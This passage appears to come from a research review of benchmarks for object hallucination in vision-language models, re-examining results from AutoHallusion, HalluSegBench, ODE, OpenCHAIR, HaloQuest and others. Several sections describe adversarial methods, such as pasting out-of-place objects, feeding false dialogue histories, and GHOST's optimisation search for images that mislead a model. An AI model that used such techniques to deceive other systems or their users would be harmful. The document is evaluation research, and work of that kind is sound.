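| GPT-4V-Turbo | 66.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 68.8 | 56.3 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 51.4 | 59.4 | 70.6 | 43.4 | 31.8 |
| miniGPT-4 | 51.0 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 39.7 | 39.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.5 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 33.8 | 27.3 |
| Claude 3 | 37.1 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 24.7 | 22.4 |

Claude 3 scored 37.1%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so its errors were systematic. One possible reason is that a model that misses the octopus will also answer no when asked whether the octopus is to the left of the monitor. The questions came from an attempt to make models fail, so the scores don't reflect typical error rates.

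The success rates were higher on real photographs than on synthetic scenes, and Wu and colleagues suggest that real scenes are harder because they are more complex. On the fixed benchmark, though, all five models did better on existence questions about real photographs, and most did worse on real photographs only when asked about position. So the benchmark gives little reason to think that real photographs cause more object hallucination.

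They also conclude that inserted objects cause more hallucinations than missing ones, but this depends on counting contradictions between a model's answers. When answers were checked only against the label, GPT-4V-Turbo was wrong about whether an object was present in 68.5% of synthetic removal cases and 62.0% of odd-object cases. Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 also did worse on removals. Insertion looks more effective because GPT-4V-Turbo contradicted itself about an object's presence in 88.5% of odd-object cases, compared with 46.0% of removals.

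The results for paired insertion are harder to interpret because the appendix appears to use "existence" only for questions about the inserted coffee maker. It puts questions about the missing beans in a separate group, which has no column in the results tables. If so, GPT-4V-Turbo's 60.5% on this strategy is the rate at which it wrongly answered "no", even though Wu and colleagues designed the strategy to make models wrongly answer "yes".

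Some of the figures for the two open models also can't be right. For LLaVA-1.5 on real-world removals, the rate for contradicting the label is 97.6%, but the overall success rate, which should include those cases, is 93.1%.

### Keeping the pasting and changing the object

The most useful result in the paper comes from an ablation, an experiment that varies one part of a method and leaves the rest alone. Wu and colleagues varied how well the pasted object suited the scene. The model was always GPT-4V-Turbo, and the method of pasting, the object size and the types of question stayed the same. The numbers are percentages of cases:

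| Pasted object | Existence error against the label | Contradictory answers on existence | Either of these | Position error against the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the scene | 27.5 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 70.9 |
| Random | 50.5 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Out of place | 62.0 | 88.5 | 93.0 | 71.2 |

The object is in every picture, so every existence error is a wrong "no" answer. These errors were more than twice as common for out-of-place objects as for objects that fit the scene.

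This comparison isolates the effect of context much better than the headline rate does. A model might deny a pasted object because the object is small or badly pasted, or because a model asked enough questions will eventually make a mistake. These problems also affect objects that fit the scene, so they can help explain the 27.5% error rate for those objects, but not the rise to 62.0% for objects that don't belong. With 200 cases in each group, the 34.5-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

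By the headline measure, shown in the "either" column, AutoHallusion succeeded in 88.0% of cases even when the object suited the scene. If the attack works nearly as well without breaking the context, its success rate is weak evidence about the effect of context. Position errors also barely changed.

The 27.5% reflects more than poor perception, however, because context can also help a model reach the right answer. A model that can't make out a stapler pasted onto a desk may still say it is there, because desks often have staplers. If the model saw an octopus there just as poorly, it would say no.

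The results for random objects suggest that this help matters a lot. Replacing a fitting object with a random one, which will usually be out of place too, added 23 points, while choosing a deliberately odd one added only 11.5 more. The gap is therefore best read as the total effect of context, including both correct guesses about fitting objects and wrong denials of odd ones.

The objects also differ between the groups. Those that suit a generated office or kitchen might be easier to recognise than those a model picks as bizarre. The scene might also already contain another object of the same kind as the fitting one, such as a second mug, which would make "yes" correct even without the inserted object. A stricter experiment would paste the same octopus at the same size onto a desk and onto a coral reef, then compare the answers.

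### Could the model just be failing to see it?

Object size matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues repeated the odd-object test on GPT-4V-Turbo with four sizes:

| Object size (pixels) | Share of the image (%) | Existence error against the label (%) | Contradictory answers on existence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 1.0 | 78.5 | 96.0 |
| 200 × 200 | 3.8 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| 300 × 300 | 8.6 | 54.0 | 80.5 |
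| 400 × 400 | 15.3 | 43.5 | 74.0 |

They attribute this trend to the vision encoder failing on small objects, which they distinguish from hallucination. They chose a default size of 200 pixels as a compromise between limiting these failures and keeping the attack effective. Many of the errors at that size are therefore probably encoder failures.

But an object that takes up 15% of the picture is hard to miss, and GPT-4V-Turbo still gave at least one answer denying that it was there in 43.5% of cases. Poor vision seems unlikely to explain all of these cases. The comparison is imperfect, since a bigger object also hides more of the scene and so weakens the context.

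A test of fitting and odd objects at every size would help. If the gap between them stayed near 35 points for large objects, that would be strong evidence that context can override a clear view. If the gap disappeared, context would matter only when the object is hard to see, which would be much less worrying because people also fall back on context when they can't see something well.

A further ablation gives some evidence that expectations play a role. In the main experiment, each model was tested on pictures designed around its own associations. Wu and colleagues then tested all five models on the pictures designed around GPT-4V-Turbo's associations. On odd objects, existence errors fell from 75.5% to 66.5% for Gemini Pro Vision, from 87.4% to 70.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 89.8% to 61.8% for miniGPT-4. Claude 3 stayed at about 82%.

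The drop for three of the four models suggests that each associates objects with scenes somewhat differently, and does worst when a picture violates its own associations. If poor visual recognition caused all the errors, it shouldn't matter much which model had picked the object. The drop also means that the main results don't rank the models fairly. On the shared pictures, miniGPT-4 made about as many existence errors on odd objects as GPT-4V-Turbo, though those pictures targeted GPT-4V-Turbo.

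### Pasted objects look pasted

Wu and colleagues pasted objects in rather than inpainting them, to make sure the object appeared in the picture and to avoid artifacts. However, they concede in their limitations section that the edited images show strong visible signs of manual work. A cut-out octopus casts no shadow on the desk and its lighting may not match the room's, so a model might take it for a sticker.

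This is a bigger problem for the headline rates than for the ablation, because only the ablation compares fitting and odd objects that were all treated the same way.

Pasting leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, which inpainting may not. Wu and colleagues compared the edited images with the originals using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ and is zero for identical sets. It was between 120 and 162 for the two kinds of insertion, but 220 for synthetic removals and 364 for real-world ones. These are rough estimates from 200 images or fewer, but they suggest that DALL-E 2 changed more of the image than the erased object.

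### Swapping one object for another

A swap, such as turning a zebra into a cow, can test for both errors with a single edit.

*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) presents HalluSegBench, a benchmark built using swaps. It is for vision-language models that do segmentation, which means they respond to a request by marking the pixels they assign to an object. The marked pixels are called a mask. If a model hallucinates a zebra that is not in the image, the mask shows where the model placed it, which a plain yes does not.

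The benchmark has 3,673 pairs of images and covers 816 object classes. The original images come from two segmentation datasets, RefCOCO and ReasonSeg. GPT-4o made the second image in each pair by replacing one object with something similar, such as an elephant with a giraffe or a bowl with a teapot. Grounded SAM then outlined the new object, and people removed pairs with visible artifacts or bad outlines. Slightly under half the pairs are for testing and the rest for training.

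The formal definition requires every pixel outside the swapped object to stay the same. But when Li and colleagues describe the editing, they claim only that GPT-4o preserves the scene's layout and realism, which is a weaker condition.

Each pair allows four requests:

| Image | Request: the zebra | Request: the cow |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a zebra | Outline it | Outline nothing |
| Edited, with a cow | Outline nothing | Outline it |

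Asking for the cow in the original changes only the words, as an ordinary existence test does. Asking for the zebra in the edited version keeps the words and changes the image. Li and colleagues score both with intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number that are in either. Let $M$ be the zebra's true mask in the original and $M'$ the cow's true mask in the edited image. A hat marks a mask drawn by the model, and a prime marks the edited image:

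$$\Delta\text{IoU}_{\text{textual}} = \text{IoU}(\hat M_{\text{zebra}}, M) - \text{IoU}(\hat M_{\text{cow}}, M)$$

$$\Delta\text{IoU}_{\text{visual}} = \text{IoU}(\hat M_{\text{zebra}}, M) - \text{IoU}(\hat M'_{\text{zebra}}, M')$$

A perfect model scores 1 on both. A model that outlines the same animal whatever the request scores about 0, but so does a model that never outlines anything. A model that draws sloppy outlines can't score well either, even if it never hallucinates.

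The other metric, the Confusion Mask Score (CMS), looks only at masks for absent objects. Let $A$ be the part of the mask that lands on the object that is really there, and $B$ the part that lands elsewhere. With the weight that Li and colleagues chose, and $M$ standing for the true mask of whichever object is there,

$$\text{CMS} = \frac{3|A| + |B|}{3|M|}.$$

Suppose the cow covers 1,000 pixels, and a model asked to outline a zebra outlines 800 of them plus 300 pixels of grass. Its CMS is $(2400+300)/3000 = 0.9$. Outlining exactly the cow scores 1. A model that never outlines anything scores 0, the best possible result, so CMS has to be read alongside the IoU scores.

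Here are the results for requests that name the object directly:

| Model | CMS, words swapped (lower is better) | CMS, image swapped (lower is better) | ΔIoU, words swapped (higher is better) | ΔIoU, image swapped (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PixelLM-7B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
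| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Li and colleagues conclude that changing the image causes considerably more hallucination than changing the words. The CMS supports this for every model except VisionReasoner, with benchmark-wide averages of 0.62 for swapped images and 0.40 for swapped words. The IoU scores barely support it, averaging 0.398 for swapped images and 0.417 for swapped words. Seg-Zero, VisionReasoner and PixelLM-7B do better on that measure when the image changes.

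If swapped images really are harder, co-occurrence is one possible reason. The zebra was in the original photograph, so the rest of the scene probably still suggests a zebra after the swap, while the cow is only a plausible substitute. But GPT-4o's cow might also look a bit like the zebra it replaced, or edited images might be harder in general. It would be useful to check how well the models outline the cow in the edited image, which is one of the four requests but isn't used in either metric.

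Some of these models may also have been trained on few examples in which the requested object is missing. On a separate test with unedited photographs, LISA-7B was right only 51% of the time about whether the requested object was present. Li and colleagues attribute such results mainly to this lack of training examples. SESAME-7B was trained on examples with missing objects, and its CMS is much lower than LISA-7B's. A high CMS can therefore reflect a tendency to always draw something, as well as reliance on context.

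HalluSegBench introduces RobustSeg, a model trained on the benchmark's training pairs with an empty mask as the correct response for absent objects. Compared with SESAME-7B, RobustSeg nearly halved the CMS when the words changed, from 0.20 to 0.11. The improvement was small when the image changed, from 0.43 to 0.40, even though RobustSeg had been trained on the same kind of edit.

Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, both from 2025, reason in steps before drawing a mask. This did not clearly protect them from hallucination, and VisionReasoner had the worst CMS of all the models when the words changed.

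### Edited images in a conversation

In a conversation, earlier answers can also mislead a model. VisDiaHalBench (Cao et al., 2024) tests this with five-turn dialogues about photographs from the GQA dataset and edited versions of them. Later questions refer back to the same objects, so a mistake can carry over from one turn to the next.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on it for *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*. They asked only the final question of each of 5,000 dialogues, and always about the original photograph. The model saw either no earlier dialogue, a dialogue with correct answers or one with false answers. The table gives the percentage of final questions answered correctly:

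| Model | No history | Correct history | False history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 77.2 | 86.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (2024) | 69.8 | 87.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 73.5 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 75.6 | 87.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 80.9 | 88.4 | 54.6 |

The image is the same in all three columns, so these numbers measure the effect of the text, not of any edit. They also cover errors other than object hallucination. In one example, a false history about an object's colour leads LLaVA-1.5 to answer "maroon" instead of "green".

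Newer models are not reliably better at resisting a false history. InternVL3.5-8B lost 39 points, not far from LLaVA-1.5's 46, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost more than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gained the least from a correct history, so it may give less weight to earlier turns, whether they are right or wrong.

The same effect could account for some of AutoHallusion's contradictions. AutoHallusion also puts text before some of its questions, including captions written by the model being tested. GPT-4V-Turbo contradicted itself in 85.5% of cases even when the pasted object belonged in the scene. If a caption left the object out, the model may have based its answer on the caption rather than the picture. Reporting results for the plain existence question separately from results for the versions with added text would show how much the added text contributes to the contradictions.

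## Generating whole scenes from chosen pairs of objects

Editing an existing picture limits which objects can be shown together. An image generator can draw a dog with a frisbee or a dog with a typewriter from a single sentence. *ODE* (Open-Set Dynamic Evaluation; Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) uses this freedom to choose pairs of objects that differ in how often they normally appear together. The evaluation is "dynamic" because researchers can generate new images whenever the old ones may have ended up in training data.

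### From a pair of objects to a set of questions

ODE starts from a weighted graph

$$G=(V,A,E,W).$$

The nodes $V$ are object concepts and $A$ holds their attributes, such as colours and actions. An edge in $E$ joins two objects that have appeared together, and its weight in $W$ records how often. Tu and colleagues took the concepts from AMBER, a 2023 benchmark with 1,004 photographs and 337 kinds of object. Some concepts are environments, such as grass, and the rest are things that might be in one. A pair can be two things, or a thing and an environment.

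Let $c_{i,j}$ be the number of times objects $V_i$ and $V_j$ occur together. Four rules pick the pairs:

| Rule | Condition on the pair | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $(V_i,V_j)\in\arg\max_{i,j} c_{i,j}$ | The most frequent pairs |
| Long-tail | $\epsilon < c_{i,j} < \delta$ | Pairs that occur together, but less often |
| Random | $(V_i,V_j)\sim\text{Uniform}(V\times V)$ | Any two objects, whatever their count |
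| Fictional | $c_{i,j}=0$ | Pairs with no record of occurring together |

The Random and Fictional rules probably overlap a lot. The 337 objects form 56,616 possible pairs. If the counts come from AMBER's photographs, each photograph would have to contribute an average of 28 new pairs to cover half of them. Most randomly chosen pairs have therefore probably never occurred together, so the two rules should give similar results.

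The Standard rule might select a dog and a frisbee, for example. ODE gives each object attributes and fills a template with the objects and their attributes, which produces a prompt like "a picture of a black running dog and a yellow frisbee". It adds keywords to get a clear, concise photograph and avoid incomplete bodies. A diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion 1.5, then generates several versions from different random starting points. ODE runs an object detector on each version and discards the image if the detector's confidence in either the dog or the frisbee is below 0.65.

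The model receives each surviving image with the request "Please describe this image" and several yes-or-no questions. Some are about the dog and the frisbee, some are about absent objects that often accompany them, perhaps a person, and others are about attributes, such as whether the dog is black. Tu and colleagues selected 40 combinations of concepts across the four levels, which produced 808 images and 8,786 test pairs, or about 11 per image. Each rule's score rests on at most 40 combinations, so a few awkward ones could noticeably change it.

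The rules also differ in the attributes they give objects, not only in how rare the pair is. Standard and Long-tail scenes get common attributes, while Random and Fictional scenes get random ones, which can produce a yellow deer. If a model fails to recognise the deer, the reason may be its colour rather than the rarity of the pair.

### Do models hallucinate more on rarer pairs?

Five of the eight models did better on Random scenes than on Standard ones, although Tu and colleagues report that hallucinations increase in the Random and Fictional categories. LLaVA-1.5, for example, answered 74.7% of the existence questions correctly on Random scenes and 69.5% on Standard ones. Seven of the eight models did worst on Long-tail scenes.

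Accuracy combines false yeses with false noes, and the published scores contain enough information to separate them. Tu and colleagues treat "no" as the answer to be found. Recall $R$ is therefore the share of absent objects that the model correctly denies, and precision $P$ is the share of its "no" answers that are right. If $q$ is the share of questions about absent objects, then

$$\text{false-yes rate}=1-R, \qquad \text{false-no rate}=R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

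The value of $q$ follows from the accuracy, and it comes out close to two-thirds throughout. This gives the following rates, as rounded percentages:

| Model | False yes: Standard | Long-tail | Random | Fictional | False no: Standard | Long-tail | Random | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 87 | 92 | 89 | 88 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| CogVLM | 74 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
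| MiniGPT-4 | 52 | 51 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 16 |
| InstructBLIP | 48 | 70 | 45 | 44 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 14 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45 | 67 | 30 | 33 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35 | 41 | 17 | 23 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 34 | 36 | 19 | 21 | 5 | 17 | 17 | 23 |
| Cambrian | 32 | 40 | 17 | 20 | 5 | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| Average | 51 | 60 | 43 | 44 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 15 |

As pairs become rarer, false noes rise from an average of 3% to 15%. False yeses peak on Long-tail scenes and are lowest on Random and Fictional ones. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy improved on Random scenes because two-thirds of the questions concern absent objects, so the drop in false yeses outweighed the rise in false noes.

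This is roughly what one would expect from models that rely on context. A dog and a frisbee both suggest a park, so a model is more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an absent person or ball. A deer and a keyboard don't suggest any one scene, so a model is more likely to reject an absent object correctly, but also to answer "no" when asked about the keyboard. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of false "no" when they pasted out-of-place objects into pictures. The two models that barely follow this pattern, mPLUG-Owl and CogVLM, answer "yes" to almost everything.

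However, the images could produce some of the same pattern. A generator may draw odd pairs badly, and the detector may miss this. The generator may also add a person to the dog-and-frisbee scene, because people often accompany dogs and frisbees in its training data too. If the image is still labeled as having no person, a correct "yes" is counted as false. Such label errors are more likely in familiar scenes, so they would make false yeses look more common there.

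Captions show even less of a trend. CHAIR, here the share of mentioned objects that count as hallucinated, averages between 46% and 50% under all four rules. LLaVA-1.5's score rises at each step, from 38.9% on Standard scenes to 44.5%, 45.2% and then 48.0% on Fictional ones. Cambrian's score rises from 36.3% to 45.0%, falls to 30.9%, then rises to 34.5%.

The results table also seems to contain errors. InternVL-2.5's four captioning scores on Standard scenes are identical to Qwen2-VL's on Random scenes. The InternVL-2.5 row is probably the wrong one, since it has the model mentioning an unusually low share of the listed objects for Standard scenes.

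The attribute scores have a similar problem. LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy on Standard attributes is 62.9%, which is too low to be any average of its scores on the three kinds of attribute that make up the total, since each of those is at least 66.9%.

### When a correct caption counts as a hallucination

In the ODE results, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score rises from 7.7% on AMBER's photographs to 38.9% on generated Standard scenes, which are supposed to show the easy, familiar pairs. Tu and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks overestimate models because of leaked training data and overfitting. But the two scores also depend on different lists of objects, which may explain part of the gap.

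People annotated the objects in AMBER's photographs by hand, whereas ODE's labels start from the objects named in the prompt. The published filter checks that those objects are present, but it doesn't rule out others. A running dog needs ground to run on, and the generator might also add trees, a fence or the dog's owner. If the labels list only the dog and the frisbee, a caption that correctly mentions the fence is marked as hallucinating it.

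Tu and colleagues write, "Our concept list includes all objects present in the images." If that is true, the objection fails. They may have run the detector over the whole list of concepts and labelled everything it found, but they don't describe searching for extra objects or having people check that nothing was missing. Asking the generator for a "concise" picture should reduce extra objects but can't guarantee that there are none.

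It wouldn't take many missing labels to produce the jump. LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned 77.7% of the listed objects in Standard scenes. If each list had two objects, that is about 1.55 per caption, and a single additional object would give a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+1.55}\approx 39\%.$$

That is almost exactly the published figure. The calculation assumes the lists are that short, so it shows only that one unlisted object per caption would be enough to produce it.

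Two other results point the same way. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned only 50.4% of the listed objects in AMBER's photographs, so its captions of generated scenes seem both more complete and far less accurate. Short object lists would produce this combination, because a caption can easily mention everything on a short list and also mention objects that aren't on it. LLaVA-1.5's answers to existence questions also changed much less than its captions did. Its false-yes rate was 29% on AMBER and 30% on Random scenes, while its CHAIR score was almost six times as high on Random scenes as on AMBER. The absent objects differ between the two tests, but such a large rise in real hallucination should have had some effect on the answers to direct questions.

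### How often are the unlisted objects really there?

In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) measured this problem on OpenCHAIR, their own benchmark of generated scenes. They built it because CHAIR covers only 80 object types and uses a coarse synonym list. If a picture shows a child playing the drums and the caption says "A man playing the guitar", CHAIR finds no hallucination, because it treats "man" as a synonym of "child" and doesn't have guitars on its list.

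To cover more objects, Ben-Kish and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write captions in the style of COCO but with less common objects. They then used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from about 5,000 of these captions, and people removed the 3% of images that didn't fit their captions or were of poor quality. The images show around 2,400 types of object, including corkscrews, pine cones and wheelchairs, and more than half of the types appear at most three times.

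The scoring has no fixed list of objects. A program extracts the concrete nouns from the tested model's caption. A language model reads the caption that generated the image and judges whether such an image contains each object, answering yes, no or unsure. Leaving out the unsure cases, which make up less than 2%, the score is

$$\text{OCH}=\frac{n_h}{n_h+n_e},$$

where $n_h$ is the number of "no" answers and $n_e$ the number of "yes" answers. The judge never sees the image. If the generator added a lamp that the original caption didn't mention, the judge will probably call the lamp a hallucination.

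Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they checked 428 objects per captioning model by hand:

| Captioning model | Flagged as hallucinated | Flagged but in the image | Flagged and really absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 75 | 44 | 31 |
| OFA-Large | 91 | 45 | 46 |
| BLIP-2 | 96 | 42 | 54 |
| GIT-Base | 102 | 36 | 66 |

Overall, 46% of the objects that OpenCHAIR called hallucinated were in the picture, but it missed only two of 199 hallucinations. This is why Ben-Kish and colleagues can report a higher balanced accuracy for OpenCHAIR than for CHAIR (0.945 against 0.844 for BLIP-2). Balanced accuracy gives real and hallucinated objects equal weight, but most mentioned objects are real, so wrongly flagging even a tenth of them nearly doubles the apparent hallucination rate.

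The four models rank the same with or without the wrong flags, because each received a similar number of them. So OpenCHAIR may still be useful for comparing models, even if its percentages are too high. Comparisons between models within ODE could be valid for the same reason, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the comparison between ODE and AMBER, whose labels come from different sources.

Missing labels may not explain the whole difference between photographs and generated scenes. The human check found that 11.6% of the objects mentioned for OpenCHAIR's images were absent, compared with 2.6% of the objects CHAIR considered in COCO photographs. Some of ODE's jump could therefore be real as well. The photographs would be easier, though, because all four models had trained on COCO captions and the photographs were scored on only 80 common types of object.

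Researchers continue to use OpenCHAIR. *AdaIAT* (2026) reports results on 2,000 of its images, though for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023.

### Scenes that contradict common sense

In *PhD*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) generated 750 images that conflict with common sense, such as trees growing underwater or a car with square wheels. A rare pair, such as a deer next to a keyboard, is unusual but doesn't contradict what people know about either object. ChatGPT expanded a few handwritten examples into more descriptions, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and Doubao drew them. When an image came out wrong, the team changed the prompt or inpainted part of the image, and discarded the case if that also failed.

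Each image has two questions. One asks about what the picture shows, such as "Are there trees growing underwater?", and the other about what one would normally expect, such as "Is there coral growing underwater?" The score, called the PhD Index, is the harmonic mean of the share of yes-questions and the share of no-questions answered correctly:

$$\text{PhD Index}=\frac{2R_{\text{yes}}R_{\text{no}}}{R_{\text{yes}}+R_{\text{no}}}.$$

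A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.5.

On object questions, LLaVA-1.6-13B fell from 0.789 on ordinary photographs to 0.529 on the strange images, barely above chance. Qwen-VL, from 2023, fell from 0.784 to 0.675. But only 172 of the 750 images test objects, and the photographs come with different questions. Strange scenes also aren't always harder. Across all five kinds of question, which cover objects, attributes, counts, positions and emotions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.534 on the strange images and 0.443 on the photographs.

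Some of the labels also look doubtful. For a picture of books in a swimming pool, the question "Is there water in a swimming pool?" is labeled "no", but a generator asked for books in a pool could easily draw them floating in water. Questions about animals in a picture of computers in a forest and lava in a picture of ice cream in a volcano have the same problem. The descriptions add an odd object but don't exclude the usual one, so "yes" might be right unless someone checked every image for the usual object.

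*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by having people look at the images before the questions were final. The researchers took generated images from public Midjourney and Stable Diffusion galleries, favouring popular ones, and kept those that people found unusual but understandable. People and language models then wrote questions about them, and experienced annotators reviewed the results. This gives better labels, but the researchers had less control over the combinations of objects because they could choose only from existing images.

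The HaloQuest evaluation set has 391 questions about generated images and 217 about real ones. Half of the questions have a false premise, meaning they assume something the image contradicts. Human raters judged that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 80.4% of the false-premise questions correctly, GPT-4o 68.5%, and LLaVA-13B 2.3%. The tests of Gemini and GPT-4o left out images with people in them, so the comparison with LLaVA-13B is not exact.

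Over all question types in HaloQuest, 14 of the 16 models did better on generated images than on real ones. ODE's captioning scores were much worse on generated images. The tasks are too different for one result to refute the other, but HaloQuest shows that models don't fail on images simply because they are generated, at least when people have checked the questions against the picture.

Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.97 between the models' scores on generated and real images, and concluded that generated images can measure a model's ability accurately. The correlation is high partly because the models' scores range so widely, from about 6% to 79%. A single model's two scores can still differ greatly. BEiT-3, for example, scored 41.2% on generated images and 26.3% on real ones. The high correlation supports using generated images to rank models, but it doesn't mean that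 the error rate on one kind of image applies to the other.

*Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) introduces VHTest, which generates a description based on pictures that have already made a model hallucinate, then uses DALL-E 3 to draw new images from it. On 30 such images, three models from 2023 averaged 14.4% accuracy. Accuracy was much higher when the descriptions were based on pictures that hadn't made the models hallucinate, so the 14.4%, like AutoHallusion's scores, doesn't reflect a typical error rate.

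VHTest compared four generators, and the tested models were least accurate on images from DALL-E 3. Unlike the other three, DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts to add detail. This probably improves the pictures, but each added detail can also introduce an object that the original description didn't mention. If a test takes its labels from that description, such a generator could make the missing-label problem worse.

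Generators can also produce the wrong objects. Chen and colleagues give the example of a prompt for peaches that produced pears. A detector like ODE's should reject many such images, but only when it can tell the requested object from the one generated.

### Newer models and the missing original

All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and scores for current models on such tests are hard to find. The newest models in ODE's results are InternVL-2.5 and Qwen2-VL, both from 2024. On existence questions, they wrongly answered "yes" far less often than most of the older models, but wrongly answered "no" about as often on rare pairs.

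*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest results for newer systems. Its benchmark, UniHall, draws on existing tests, including BEAF, with some images edited by hand. On questions about whether an object exists, Qwen3-VL-8B had a hallucination rate of 14.0%, compared with 9.5% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B and between 21.5% and 24% for versions of LLaVA-1.6. The gap between the two Qwen models may be within the margin of error, since the test appears, from the scores, to have had about 200 questions. Recent models still make existence errors, but these results can't show how the same models would handle ODE's Fictional pairs.

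The main advantage of generating a scene is that researchers can choose what goes in it. They can put a deer with a keyboard without having to find a photograph of the two together or a setting that would fit both. This lets them compare hundreds of pairs that differ in how often they occur together, which would be very difficult with photographs alone.

A fully generated scene has no matched original to compare it with. If a model answers that there is no keyboard next to the deer, the reason could be the deer, the way the generator drew the keyboard, or the keyboard's size or position. ODE can compare only average scores between groups of scenes, and those groups differ in all these ways. Tu and colleagues also found that scores changed a lot when they used a different generator for the same kind of pairs.

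*AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (2024) offers a partial substitute. GPT-4V describes a real photograph, GPT-3.5 corrects and shortens the description, and an image generator makes a new picture from it. The tested model then answers the same POPE questions about both images. This keeps the main objects the same, so it can help measure the effect of generation. But a short description can't preserve the photograph's exact layout, and anything it leaves out may disappear or change in the new picture.

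Generating the scene first and then editing it, as AutoHallusion does in its synthetic version, allows a closer match. Researchers can still choose the objects freely, and each edited scene has an unedited original, but the risk of editing artifacts returns.

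## Searching for images on which a particular model fails

ODE's sampling rules fix the pairs of objects before any model receives a picture, and AutoHallusion prompts the tested model to name an object that would be out of place. A search relies much more heavily on the model's answers, because it uses the response to each picture to choose the next one. This can find failures nobody would have thought to test for, such as a model reporting leopards in pictures of beads. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a program that keeps looking for failures will usually find some.

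### How GHOST builds a misleading picture

*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) starts from a photograph that lacks some object, such as a picture of a banana on a plate with no knife. The tested model correctly answers that there is no knife. *GHOST* then searches for a similar picture, still without a knife, for which the model answers that there is one.

GHOST adjusts a summary of the photograph to make "Yes" more probable. Adjusting the image generator's inputs directly would mean tracing the effect of each adjustment through the generator, the picture and the tested model, which is slow and takes a lot of memory. The summary is a single vector $c$ produced by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A diffusion model called Stable Diffusion unCLIP can draw a picture from such a vector.

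The tested model needs a whole row of vectors from its own vision encoder, so Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained a small network, the mapper $\Pi$, to predict that row from $c$. The mapper makes one copy of $c$ for each position in the row, attaches a learned vector that marks the position, and passes every copy through the same layers. GHOST can then adjust $c$ to minimise

$$-\log p(\text{Yes}\mid q,\Pi(c)) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{clip}}\cos(c,e) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{reg}}\lVert c-c_0\rVert^2 .$$

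The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to answer yes to the question $q$, "Do you see a knife in the image?". The second penalises similarity between $c$ and $e$, CLIP's embedding of text about a knife. This penalty is meant to keep an actual knife out of the picture. The third keeps $c$ close to $c_0$, the vector of the original photograph.

For Qwen2.5-VL, this takes up to 100 steps and stops when the probability of "Yes" reaches 0.8. The generator then draws the picture, starting from a partly noised version of the original photograph so that most of the layout survives. It makes up to four attempts per photograph. An attempt succeeds if the object detector OWLv2 doesn't find a knife and the tested model answers "Yes" for the finished picture. The model has to answer again because the mapper loses information. When GPT-4 rated answers based on the mapped vectors, Qwen2.5-VL's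 scored 76% as high as its answers based on real images, and LLaVA-1.6's scored 54.5% as high.

Nothing in the formula says which cue to add. In the banana picture, the stem came to resemble the edge of a knife.

### What the success rates count

The main experiment covered ten of COCO's object types. For each type, the team started with photographs not labelled as containing the object and took the 1,000 that CLIP rated closest to the object's name. They then dropped any photograph for which the model being tested already output "yes".

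| Model | Photographs searched | Successes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4 |

The search was easier for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons before answering, than for the other two models. The penalty on resembling the object had a weight of 0.5 instead of 15, and the generator had five attempts instead of four. The model's high rate may partly reflect these settings, so it is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model easier to mislead.

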